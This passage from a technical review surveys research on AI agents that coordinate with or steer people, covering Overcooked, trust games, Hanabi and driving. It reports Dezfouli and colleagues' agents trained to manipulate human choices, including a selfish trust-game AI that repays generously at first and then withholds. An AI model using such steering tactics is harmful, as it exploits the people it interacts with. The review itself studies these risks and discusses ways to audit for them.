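$$G(h_t) = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m), \qquad r^{\text{steer}}_t = \max\left(G(h_{t+10}) - G(h_t),\, 0\right)$$

If play equally resembles that of two teams, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.3, $G$ is 0.6. If the resemblance shifts over the next ten steps to 80% for the higher-scoring team and 20% for the other, $G$ rises to 0.78 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.18.

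In the human study, ten people played alone with the AI and another 20 played in pairs with it. The steering agent's two significant gains came in kitchens that depend heavily on passing items along. In Pipeline, with one person, its teams averaged 251 points, against 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, with two people, its teams averaged 479, against 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. People still trusted the AI teammates less than their human teammates.

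These results are weaker evidence of steering than those of Hong and colleagues. The agent trained with frozen partners, and the team's play can move towards a better pattern because the agent changes its own part, even if it doesn't influence the person. A test with a partner who cannot be influenced would have helped to separate this explanation from steering.

### Shaping choices with a model of how people learn

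The agents in Overcooked shared a reward with their partners. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave the agent goals of its own. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict people's choices from their earlier choices and rewards. They then froze this model, used RL to train an agent to steer it, and tested the agent on new people. In the tasks where the agent responded to individuals, the network tracked each person's history in its memory, and the agent used that memory to choose its actions.

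Like the cloned cook, the network imitates recorded people. But its memory lets it reproduce some of the ways people learn from experience, so an agent can practice changing the network's behavior.

In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay a reward, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It still got 157 people to choose its target square 70% of the time. One tactic was to reward the target until the person favored it, then use up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to pick it and so unlikely to see them. The tactics depended on how people learn, as an agent trained against a standard learning algorithm, rather than a model of human learning, got the human model to choose the target only 58% of the time.

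In another task, people had to press the space bar when a common shape appeared but not when a rare one did. The agent raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by choosing when the rare shapes appeared.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round the person received 20 units and could send any part of them to the AI. The experimenters tripled what the person sent, and the AI returned between none and all of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a selfish AI, whose reward was the amount it kept, and a fair one, whose only reward came at the end:

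$$-\left|E_{AI} - E_{\text{person}}\right|$$

where $E$ stands for total earnings. They tested the selfish AI on 209 people and the fair one on 155, and compared them with random repayments to 232 people. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) gives approximate earnings for the AI and for both players together, and subtracting one from the other gives the person's share:

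| AI's repayments | AI earned | Person earned | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 270 | 145 | 415 |
| Fair | 230 | 240 | 470 |
| Random | 190 | 260 | 450 |

People who played with the selfish AI ended up, on average, with about 55 units less than the 200 they would have kept by never sending anything. The AI repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

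The fair AI led people to send more, and the two players together earned the most with it. But people themselves earned slightly more when repayments were random, because random repayments return half the tripled sum on average. The fair AI was rewarded for equal earnings, so it had no incentive to leave the person with more than itself.

### The objection that steering serves any goal

The selfish and fair agents were trained the same way, except for the reward. Steering works just as well for exploiting people as for helping them. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that the same framework can serve "cooperative ends", and built the fair AI to demonstrate this. They also hope that finding these weaknesses will help people avoid manipulation. In a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli said the outcome depends on how responsibly people set up the technology,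 and called for proper governance.

Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword". They argue that an agent that knows something its partner doesn't can act as a coach, but an agent with the wrong objective can do harm by steering people. Their example is recommender systems, which can waste users' time and increase polarization. They want future agents to account for their own uncertainty.

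That would help when a well-meaning designer has made a mistake, but it would not stop someone who wants the selfish AI. Knowing about the manipulation also doesn't always protect people from it. Angeliki Lazaridou, a DeepMind researcher who was not involved in the work, told proto.life that the space-bar task moves too fast for that knowledge to help her.

Outside checks may be more effective. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) proposes fitting a very small neural network to each user's recorded choices and looking for shifts outside the normal range. In its analysis, 36% of people resisted the steering, and people's earlier behavior partly predicted how susceptible they would be. Such predictions could help an auditor protect vulnerable users or help a manipulator find them.

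### Rewarding what the person can do alone

A designer who wants to help people must still decide what counts as help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats the accuracy of people's decisions and what they learn as two separate objectives. It uses data from 142 people to train policies that choose among four types of AI assistance. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) rewards an AI coach only for the learner's own skill.

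Their coach teaches people to race a simulated drone through gates. It mixes the learner's command $a^L$ with the command $a^*$ of an expert program:

$$a = \lambda a^* + (1-\lambda)a^L$$

The coach sets $\lambda$ separately for each control, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full takeover). Its goal is to maximize how well the learner would fly from this point without help. If it were rewarded for fast, safe flying now, it would have good reason to take over most of the time.

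Calculating that at every step takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues train the coach with simulated learners who have a skill level $\theta$, and reward it for each increase in skill, $\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$. Simulated beginners gain most from succeeding, while more skilled learners gain more from their mistakes. The coach can therefore earn more reward by letting a learner fail when the failure is likely to teach something. Putting the learner inside the simulator also turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent RL problem.

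Wang and colleagues then assigned each of 33 people, mostly novices, to one of three coaches. Each person flew two laps alone, then up to 15 with the coach, then two more alone. The participants controlled only the steering.

| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| RL coach | −27.9% | −3.52 |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | −11.3% | −2.00 |
| Copilot that intervenes as little as possible to prevent failure | −6.2% | −1.11 |

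Only the RL coach's group improved significantly on both measures. But most people would improve after 40 minutes of practice, so the comparison between coaches matters more than the change within one group. With 11 people in each group, the differences in favor of the RL coach had p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test laps show what people could do once the coach stopped helping, which the Overcooked studies did not measure. But the laps came straight after training, and the learners may have lost some of the improvement later.

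## Training against simulated partners that adapt back

The drone coach learned to teach because its simulated learners improved with practice. An AI teammate can learn in a similar way if its simulated partners respond to what it does. In NestRL, Biswas and colleagues first use RL to train a set of agents to adapt to a partner. They then freeze these agents and train the final agent with them as its partners.

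### Three recipes and no talking

In the main experiment, a divider splits the kitchen, and each cook can reach three of the six ingredients. The pair can make any of three salads: lettuce and onion, tomato and carrot, or potato and broccoli. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks have to chop both ingredients and put them on a shared plate, and only the cook on the right can deliver it. An episode lasts at most 40 steps, and a round is five consecutive episodes with the same pair.

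All three salads earn the same reward, so it only matters that the cooks choose the same one. They can't talk, so each has to guess the other's choice from what the other does. They never finish a salad if they insist on different recipes, and they can also run out of time if each waits to see what the other is making.

### A state that includes the partner

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes an agent that can't see everything that matters. The agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after each observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to the *interactive POMDP*, in which the state also contains a model of the partner:

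$$\mathcal{IS}_l = \mathcal{S} \times M_{l-1}, \qquad m = \langle b_P, \pi_P \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of kitchen states and $M_{l-1}$ is the set of possible models of the partner. Each interactive state pairs one kitchen state with one model $m$, which consists of the partner's belief $b_P$ and the policy $\pi_P$ that follows from it. The AI can't see the model or change it directly. It can influence the partner's belief only by doing something the partner can observe.

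Suppose the AI thinks its partner is equally likely to be a cook who makes only the tomato salad or one who will follow the AI's lead. The AI picks up a potato, and the partner walks towards the broccoli. If a follower would do that 80% of the time and the tomato cook 20% of the time, the probability that the partner is a follower rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

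A full calculation would also cover what the partner concluded from seeing the potato, what the partner thinks the AI will conclude from the walk to the broccoli, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by limiting the number of levels of reasoning. A *level-0* agent considers only the kitchen. A *level-1* agent also considers which level-0 partner it might have. A *level-2* agent considers which level-1 partner it might have, so it can predict how that partner will respond to the potato.

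Even two levels take a lot of computation. With ten models at each level, the calculation is equivalent to solving on the order of a hundred ordinary POMDPs, each of which is already hard to solve. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also warn that an agent with a limited number of levels may fail to predict a more sophisticated agent.

### One level at a time

Biswas and colleagues stop at level 2 and replace the exact calculation with training in three steps:

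1. They write three level-0 cooks by hand. Each makes only one recipe and takes the shortest path to whatever it needs next.
2. They train level-1 cooks with RL, using all three scripted cooks as partners. A level-1 cook doesn't know which partner it has, so it has to find out. Ten of these cooks serve for training, and ten more, from different random starts, for testing.
3. They freeze the ten training cooks and train a level-2 agent with them. This is the agent meant to work with people.

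At levels 1 and 2, a neural network compresses what the agent has seen and done into a short list of numbers, which is used in place of the exact belief. As in Fictitious Co-Play, the agent at each level learns to do as well as possible on average with a frozen pool of partners, but here the pool can include level-1 cooks, which still adapt after they are frozen. A frozen cook's network no longer changes, but it takes the history of play as an input, so what the AI did earlier affects which recipe the cook chooses now.

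Training two adaptive agents together would be simpler, but they could invent a private signal, such as a step to the left that means "tomatoes". The signal would help both agents as long as they kept to it, but a stranger would not understand it. An agent that trains with a frozen cook gains nothing by inventing a signal, because the cook can't learn to respond to it. The strict order of levels also narrows the problem, which helps because no learner can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, as Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022.

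### What the theorem assumes

Biswas and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. They define a *signaling convention* as a way of playing that relies on an arbitrary signal and fails when combined with any other solution to the game. Nested training never produces one, they prove, under three assumptions:

- The hand-written cooks use no such signals.
- Each learner finds the best policy for its pool of two or more partners, and some single policy is a best response to every partner in that pool.
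- Lower levels stay frozen.

The proof compares the learner's average score with the average of the best possible scores $V_j^*$ against each of the $k$ partners:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V(\pi, \pi_j) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j^*$$

The two sides are equal only if the policy does as well as possible with every partner. A level-1 cook that reaches this ceiling therefore works with scripted cooks that use no signals. A signaling policy by definition can't do this, so the level-1 cook isn't using one. The same argument then applies to level 2.

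The researchers can guarantee that the scripts contain no signals and that the lower levels stay frozen. The assumption about best responses is much harder to satisfy. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in the closely related *ConventionPlay* that a policy trained for many partners may earn less with one of them than a policy built for that partner, because it has to work out whom it is playing with. In NestRL's training, a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, so a delivery five steps later is worth about 5% less.

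The trained cooks also fell short of the best possible performance. Level-1 cooks delivered in about 88% of the episodes in which a recipe reached the plate, while a language-model agent with the same kind of scripted partner delivered every time.

The definition of a signaling convention is also narrow. It doesn't cover a habit that works with some strangers and fails with others, so the theorem does not rule out such a habit. Only an experiment can show how well the agent will do with new partners.

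### Results with new simulated partners

For comparison, Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together. The agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners but in only 18.75% with new ones. Some new pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same recipe, so they must have differed in some other habit. The success rate of agents from nested training fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

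That comparison is somewhat biased toward nested training, because the nested agents met cooks that had learned to follow, while the co-trained agents' new partners came from other co-training runs and had never learned to work with a stranger.

A fairer test changes only the training partners and keeps the network design and test partners the same. Biswas and colleagues ran this test on six designs. LIAM predicts what its partner will see and do, and LIAMX also remembers earlier episodes. PACE gets extra reward for identifying its partner, and Generalist is a plain network with a memory. The table gives success rates with ten unfamiliar adaptive cooks.

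| Design | Trained with scripted cooks | Trained with adaptive cooks |
|---|---|---|
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |

Every design improved, and three of the older ones then outscored NestRL's own. The choice of training partners evidently mattered more than the network design. When the researchers compared scores partner by partner, the gains were significant for four designs but not for PACE or LILI.

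The scores in the middle column are low because an agent trained only with scripted cooks is itself a level-1 agent, so the test paired two followers. Biswas and colleagues also selected their training and test cooks so that level-1 cooks from the two groups did badly together, which may have made the test especially hard for level-1 agents.

Scores for the older methods also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier version with eight test partners, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) reported 90% for the nested agent and 57.5% for the next best, while LIAM never completed the task. When rounds lasted 25 episodes instead of five, the nested agent reached 93.5% and no other method averaged above 65%. So a lack of time with their partners does not fully explain the older agents' lower scores.

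### Waiting, leading and probing

Level-1 cooks learned to wait for their scripted partner, committing to a recipe after it did in 85.5% of episodes, typically five steps later. The level-2 agent, which trained with these cooks, learned to commit first. It did so in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for agents trained only with scripted cooks. When it went first, its partner's first ingredient matched the agent's recipe 84% of the time.

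Nobody programmed the agent to lead, and it earned no bonus for influencing its partner. It is unclear how much leading helped. Success rates were similar when the agent led (88.7%) and when it followed (83.1%), and the difference was not significant. But these rates leave out episodes in which no recipe reached the plate, which would include the deadlocks that leading is supposed to prevent.

Biswas and colleagues also built a larger kitchen with six recipes. Each partner can make only two, and the agent doesn't know which, so choosing a recipe outright is risky. The agent learned to *probe* by picking up one ingredient and holding it. A partner who could use that ingredient picked up one of its own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 steps for a partner who couldn't.

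The agent recovered from only about one wrong guess in eight. After a wrong guess, it switched to an ingredient the partner could use 61% of the time, but only 21% of those switches led to a delivery. Its overall success rate of 77% depended on guessing right the first time, which it did in 87% of episodes, probably partly by remembering earlier episodes with the same partner.

For comparison, Biswas and colleagues tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, with no training on the game. They gave it a written description of the kitchen and a set of ready-made skills, such as "chop". It succeeded in 89% of episodes when its adaptive partners could make every recipe, compared with 82% for NestRL. When partners' abilities differed, it succeeded in only 33%, though its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth. A capable general model may therefore need no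 special training to lead an adaptive partner that can make every recipe, but GPT-6.1 had much more difficulty when it had to find out what a partner could do.

### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

In the human study, 25 people recruited online each played two rounds with NestRL and two with PACE. The PACE agent was apparently the original version, trained with scripted cooks. The two agents share most of their network design, so the comparison largely tests the effect of their training partners. Pairs made a delivery in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE ($p = 0.024$). People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive. They rated it more proactive too, but that difference was not significant.

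These figures are close to the 82% and 56% that the two agents achieved with simulated cooks, which suggests that the simulated cooks were difficult in roughly the way people are. But two similar averages from a small study don't show that people adapt as the cooks do. A level-1 cook has learned to choose among a few recipes by watching its partner, and it learns nothing after training. A person may work out a new approach during the game, get annoyed, or decide to lead. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they modeled no partners above level 2 and that people don't always adapt by reasoning about their partner.

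Deliveries with NestRL increased over the five episodes of a round, while those with PACE stayed flat. Biswas and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent adapting to the person. It could equally come from people learning the agent's habits, as Carroll and colleagues saw in their participants. The study does not report who committed first, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

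Some evidence comes from a second game, in which two agents must stand beside the same piece of fruit and collect it together. With adaptive partners, NestRL succeeded in 86% of episodes, compared with 58% for the next best method. However, no people played this version, and the problem is again to agree on one of three equally good options.

### When one convention is worth more

Because all the salads are worth the same, NestRL's agent never has to decide whether switching to a better convention is worth the trouble. That decision is central to the A/B game, and Sriraman and colleagues train for it directly. One of their tests is almost the same game, but it has eight actions instead of two and lasts 20 rounds. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare the problem to two strangers who each speak several languages and try a few before settling on the one they share best.

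ConventionPlay starts with agents trained by self-play. It tests every pair and groups agents with similar results into conventions. It then trains followers, each of which learns more than one convention but not all of them. NestRL's final agent trains only with followers, but ConventionPlay's also trains with the original fixed agents, so it has to find out whether a partner can switch conventions, and to which ones.

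When conventions differed in value, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10% to 50% with adaptive partners and losses of up to 5% with fixed ones, although in one variant of an assembly task the loss was about seven points out of 100. The losses come from the rounds the agent spends probing whether its partner will switch. In the 20-round game, when the partner always used the worst convention, the agent took three to six rounds to adopt it, while most other methods took three or fewer. Like the four-round trial in the A/B game, probing helps overall only if enough partners can switch.

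The assembly task also produced the deadlock that Biswas and colleagues describe. Even when the conventions were equally valuable, LIPO, which trains with a varied pool of fixed partners, scored 74 out of 100 with fixed partners and 8 with adaptive ones. But Fictitious Co-Play, which also trains with fixed partners, scored 90 and 83, so such training doesn't always produce an agent that waits forever. Its half-trained partners may have forced it to start the work itself. Biswas and colleagues did not include Fictitious Co-Play in their comparison.

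An agent that has learned to lead can coordinate poorly with a partner that also tries to lead. In the earlier version's matching game with unequal payoffs, two copies of ConventionPlay's agent reached 60% of the best possible score, while two copies of SyKLRBR, a method that also trains in levels but doesn't limit what the followers can do, reached 92%. In a game where the agents had to meet at a landmark, ConventionPlay's copies did slightly better than SyKLRBR's. Sriraman and colleagues tested only simulated partners, so their results don't show how the agent would do with a person who also wants to lead.

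## Hanabi and the problem of private conventions

In Overcooked, two cooks can settle on a recipe by watching each other pick up ingredients. Players of the card game Hanabi can't see their own cards, so they depend on hints from their partner, and the rules limit how much information they can share. Pairs make up for this with conventions that give each hint an extra meaning. Agents trained by self-play also invent conventions, but people don't know them.

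### One hint with two meanings

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. The third mistake ends the game, usually with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25.

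Suppose the blue stack has reached 2, the red stack has reached 1, and the other stacks are empty. Someone has already discarded one of the two red 3s. Ana's partner points to her second card and tells her it is a 3. If she can see no other 3s, her card is equally likely to be any of the nine that remain, and only the two blue ones can be played. If she takes the hint literally, she has a 2 in 9 chance of playing the card successfully.

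Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, describe two conventions from which Ana could work out what to do. Under one, a rank hint means "play this card" and a color hint means "keep it", so she should play her 3, which must be blue. Under the other, which is common among experienced players, a color hint means "play" and a rank hint means "keep", so she should keep the card, which may be the last red 3. If her partner meant "keep" and she plays it, the team loses a life, the red stack can never get past 2, and the best possible score falls from 25 to 22.

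### The codes that self-play invents

Unlike either of these conventions, the codes that self-play produces are often not easy to explain to a new player. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested 12 agents from separate runs of a strong self-play method called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted the fifth color to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

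These codes are as arbitrary as the private signals two cooks can invent when they train together. Nothing on the table connects the fifth color with the first card, so a new partner cannot work out the code.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on a 1-point lever, but agents from different runs usually settle on different ones. Two strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 points on average. They can earn 0.9 by both picking the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

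*Other-Play* builds this reasoning into training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Ordinary self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the expected score when the two players follow their parts, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, of the joint policy $\pi$. Other-Play maximizes the average score when a random symmetry $\phi$ relabels the partner's policy. The symmetry is drawn from $\Phi$, the set of ways to swap labels that leave the game unchanged. If the policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner may pull any of the nine equal levers, whereas relabelling doesn't change the policy "pull the 0.9 lever".

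Hanabi's colors are interchangeable and can be rearranged in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). During Other-Play training, each agent sees its own random rearrangement in every game. One agent's blue may be the other's green, so a code that gives blue a special meaning stops working. A hint still identifies the right cards, because the colors of the hint and the cards change together.

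Adding Other-Play to SAD raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Having the agents predict whether their own cards were playable raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points earned in games that ended on a third mistake, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Yet the same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from different random starts, so playing well with agents trained by the same method doesn't ensure that people can follow an agent.

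Other-Play removes only codes that treat interchangeable things differently. One agent used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code Other-Play doesn't remove because it works however the colors are rearranged. The method also needs a list of symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends it to a broader, learned set. Nested training needs no such list, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) got competitive scores by training all the levels at once.

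### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start with an agent that takes every hint literally. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made them, but expects both players to follow its own policy $\pi_1$ from now on:

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(x)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is what the player has seen, and $x$ is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. $B_{\pi_0}(\tau)$ gives the probability of each such history if $\pi_0$ had made all the past moves. At level 1, $\pi_0$ plays at random. A random player hints green whether or not the green card is playable, so the hint means only that the card is green. The agent still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of what they reveal. At level 2, the agent interprets past moves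 as those of a level-1 player, and so on. In theory, each level has a single solution, so separate training runs should produce the same policy.

A small game shows how off-belief learning differs from self-play. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. Self-play agents use the light, but about half use it to mean "cat" and half to mean "dog", so agents trained separately either win 10 or lose 10 when paired. Agents trained with off-belief learning give up 5 points to reveal the animal and earn a net 5 with any partner trained the same way.

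In Hanabi, the level-1 agent scored 20.92 when playing with itself, so agents can earn most of the points without any conventions. The level-4 agent scored 24.10 with itself and 23.76 with agents from other training runs. When paired with a model trained to imitate human players, the level-1 agent scored 13.56 and the level-4 agent scored 16.76, while Other-Play scored 8.55.

### Keeping the AI close to human play

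Where enough recordings exist, a designer can push the AI towards conventions that people already use. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a clone on about 235,000 online games. A plain best response to the clone may learn odd moves that happen to make the clone play better but confuse people. They therefore trained an agent that chooses

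$$\arg\max_a \left[Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log p(a \mid \tau)\right]$$

where $Q$ is the expected future score and $p$ is the probability that the clone gives to action $a$. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1. If the clone gives one move a 50% chance and another 0.1%, the rare move must be worth at least 0.62 points more before the agent will choose it. This is *regularization* towards human play. Hu and Sadigh note that it was also critical for mastering the strategy game Diplomacy.

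The final agent, piKL3, also trained with stronger and more varied human models and searched ahead during play. Fifty-six people of mixed ability averaged 17.18 points with it, 16.73 with a plain best response to the clone and 14.54 with human experts they had never met. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5, so the order is uncertain. Self-rated experts scored higher with the human experts (23.14) than with piKL3 (19.29), probably because both players knew the same few sets of conventions.

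Hu and Sadigh use the same formula without human recordings. They get $p$ from a language model prompted with an instruction, such as to play the cards whose color the partner hints. By changing the instruction, they trained one agent to use color hints for playable cards and another to use rank hints.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Different groups had tested their agents with private clones, which made results hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a shared test from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. The players all followed the H-Group conventions, a published family of strategies, but combined them in different ways.

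The researchers first trained clones, which often failed in unfamiliar positions. Clones playing together scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. The researchers then improved them by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

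Training minimizes this sum. $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual RL loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's. The resulting human proxies scored zero in fewer than 1 in 200 games. They predicted 63% of people's moves in two-player games, 3 to 8 percentage points below the clones.

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the games private so that nobody can tune an agent to them. Each registered team gets one run of 1,000 games through a server. For training, the researchers released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. Their own tests gave these average scores with the proxies:

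| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by regularized RL | Released set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
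| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With only the released games, no method matched off-belief learning in the two-player game. A best response to a clone trained on all the games matched it, but had an advantage because the proxies came from the same games. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than its results in Overcooked might suggest. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games, and in the two-player version it scored zero in at least half of them.

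### Language models as players in 2026

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models, such as OpenAI's o3, were from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones now exist. When two different models played together, their score was between the scores each got with copies of itself. Scores did not collapse as they do when self-play agents are given different partners, perhaps because the language models had learned similar conventions from human writing.

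Newer models still invent private codes when no common one exists. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play the cat-and-dog game. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by revealing the animal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own choice as the natural one. Greater ability didn't reliably help. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose to reveal the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

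A short set of written principles telling the models to avoid arbitrary conventions led them to choose the safe 5 points. But in games where they had time to form a convention, the same principles kept them from trying to form one. In a small version of Hanabi, most failures came from mismatched assumptions. For example, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, while the player who gave it did not.

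### Whether people learn the AI's conventions

The challenge's proxies use the history of the current game, so they can react to an unexpected move. But they learned from people who shared one family of conventions, and they do not learn a new partner's conventions over repeated games. An agent with a simple but unfamiliar convention will therefore score badly with them, even if people could learn it quickly.

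People can use such a convention once they know it. Hu and Sadigh had ten people each play with both of their instructed agents, one without seeing its instruction and the other after reading it. The players averaged 7.8 points without the instruction and 18.7 with it, and the number of games lost fell from six to one. A test with proxies would not show this gain.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives evidence that people also work out an AI's meaning by themselves. For each card played, the researchers calculated the chance of failure from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, which would be 7 in 9 for Ana's card. The *convention gap* is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate. It was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people and 16.4 for people playing with three older AI programs. By this calculation, people took similar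 risks with all three programs, but they failed on 14.4% of plays with one and 34.4% with another. They did better with the two programs that chose hints by reasoning about intent. The gap doesn't prove that partners share a convention, since a partner who simply hints playable cards also creates a gap. The median participant played only two games, too few to show much learning.

Some human conventions may also be hard for an AI to discover. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared players from hanab.live with agents trained at five levels of off-belief learning. People often succeeded with hints that pointed to one card but were about another. Agents didn't learn to use these hints at any level. The website's community teaches these conventions, so newcomers don't have to work them out from play.

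People who play together can also form their own conventions. In one part of a simple matching task in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), the partners in each of three pairs chose different options on the first try and the same one by the fifth. Experiments with Hanabi agents have rarely lasted long enough for researchers to look for this. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, 94 people played only two games with each partner.

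The piKL3 experiments lasted longer, with experts playing up to 20 games. They alternated between piKL3 and the plain best response, averaging 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the best response. Self-rated experts who played each agent only once had averaged 19.29 and 16.93. Learning could explain the higher scores, but the experts in the longer experiment also knew which AI they were playing with and earned money for every point, and the single-game averages come from only 14 people. Hu and colleagues report averages over all the games, so we can't tell from them whether scores rose as the experts got to know each agent.

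## Cars and robots that plan for a person's reaction

Robots that share a road or a table with people can influence them just by moving, and some researchers build this influence into the robot's plans. When a car pulls in front of another driver, for example, she has to brake or risk a crash. This works without a shared code, unlike a hint in the card game Hanabi, which helps only if both players know what it means.

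### A driver who reacts to the car's plan

Self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other drivers will go and then kept out of their way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) argues that this makes a car defensive and hard for other drivers to interpret, because the prediction ignores how the car's own movements affect them. The car in the paper merges ahead of a driver in the next lane because it expects her to brake, whereas a car that treats her as a moving obstacle merges behind her.

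To choose its plan, the car solves one optimization inside another:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $x_0$ is where the two cars are now and how they are moving, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the steering and acceleration of the robot car and the human driver over the next few moments, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards. The right-hand formula gives the driver's best response to the robot car's plan. The left-hand formula gives the plan that earns the robot car the highest total reward when the driver responds that way. The robot car carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes both cars again and replans.

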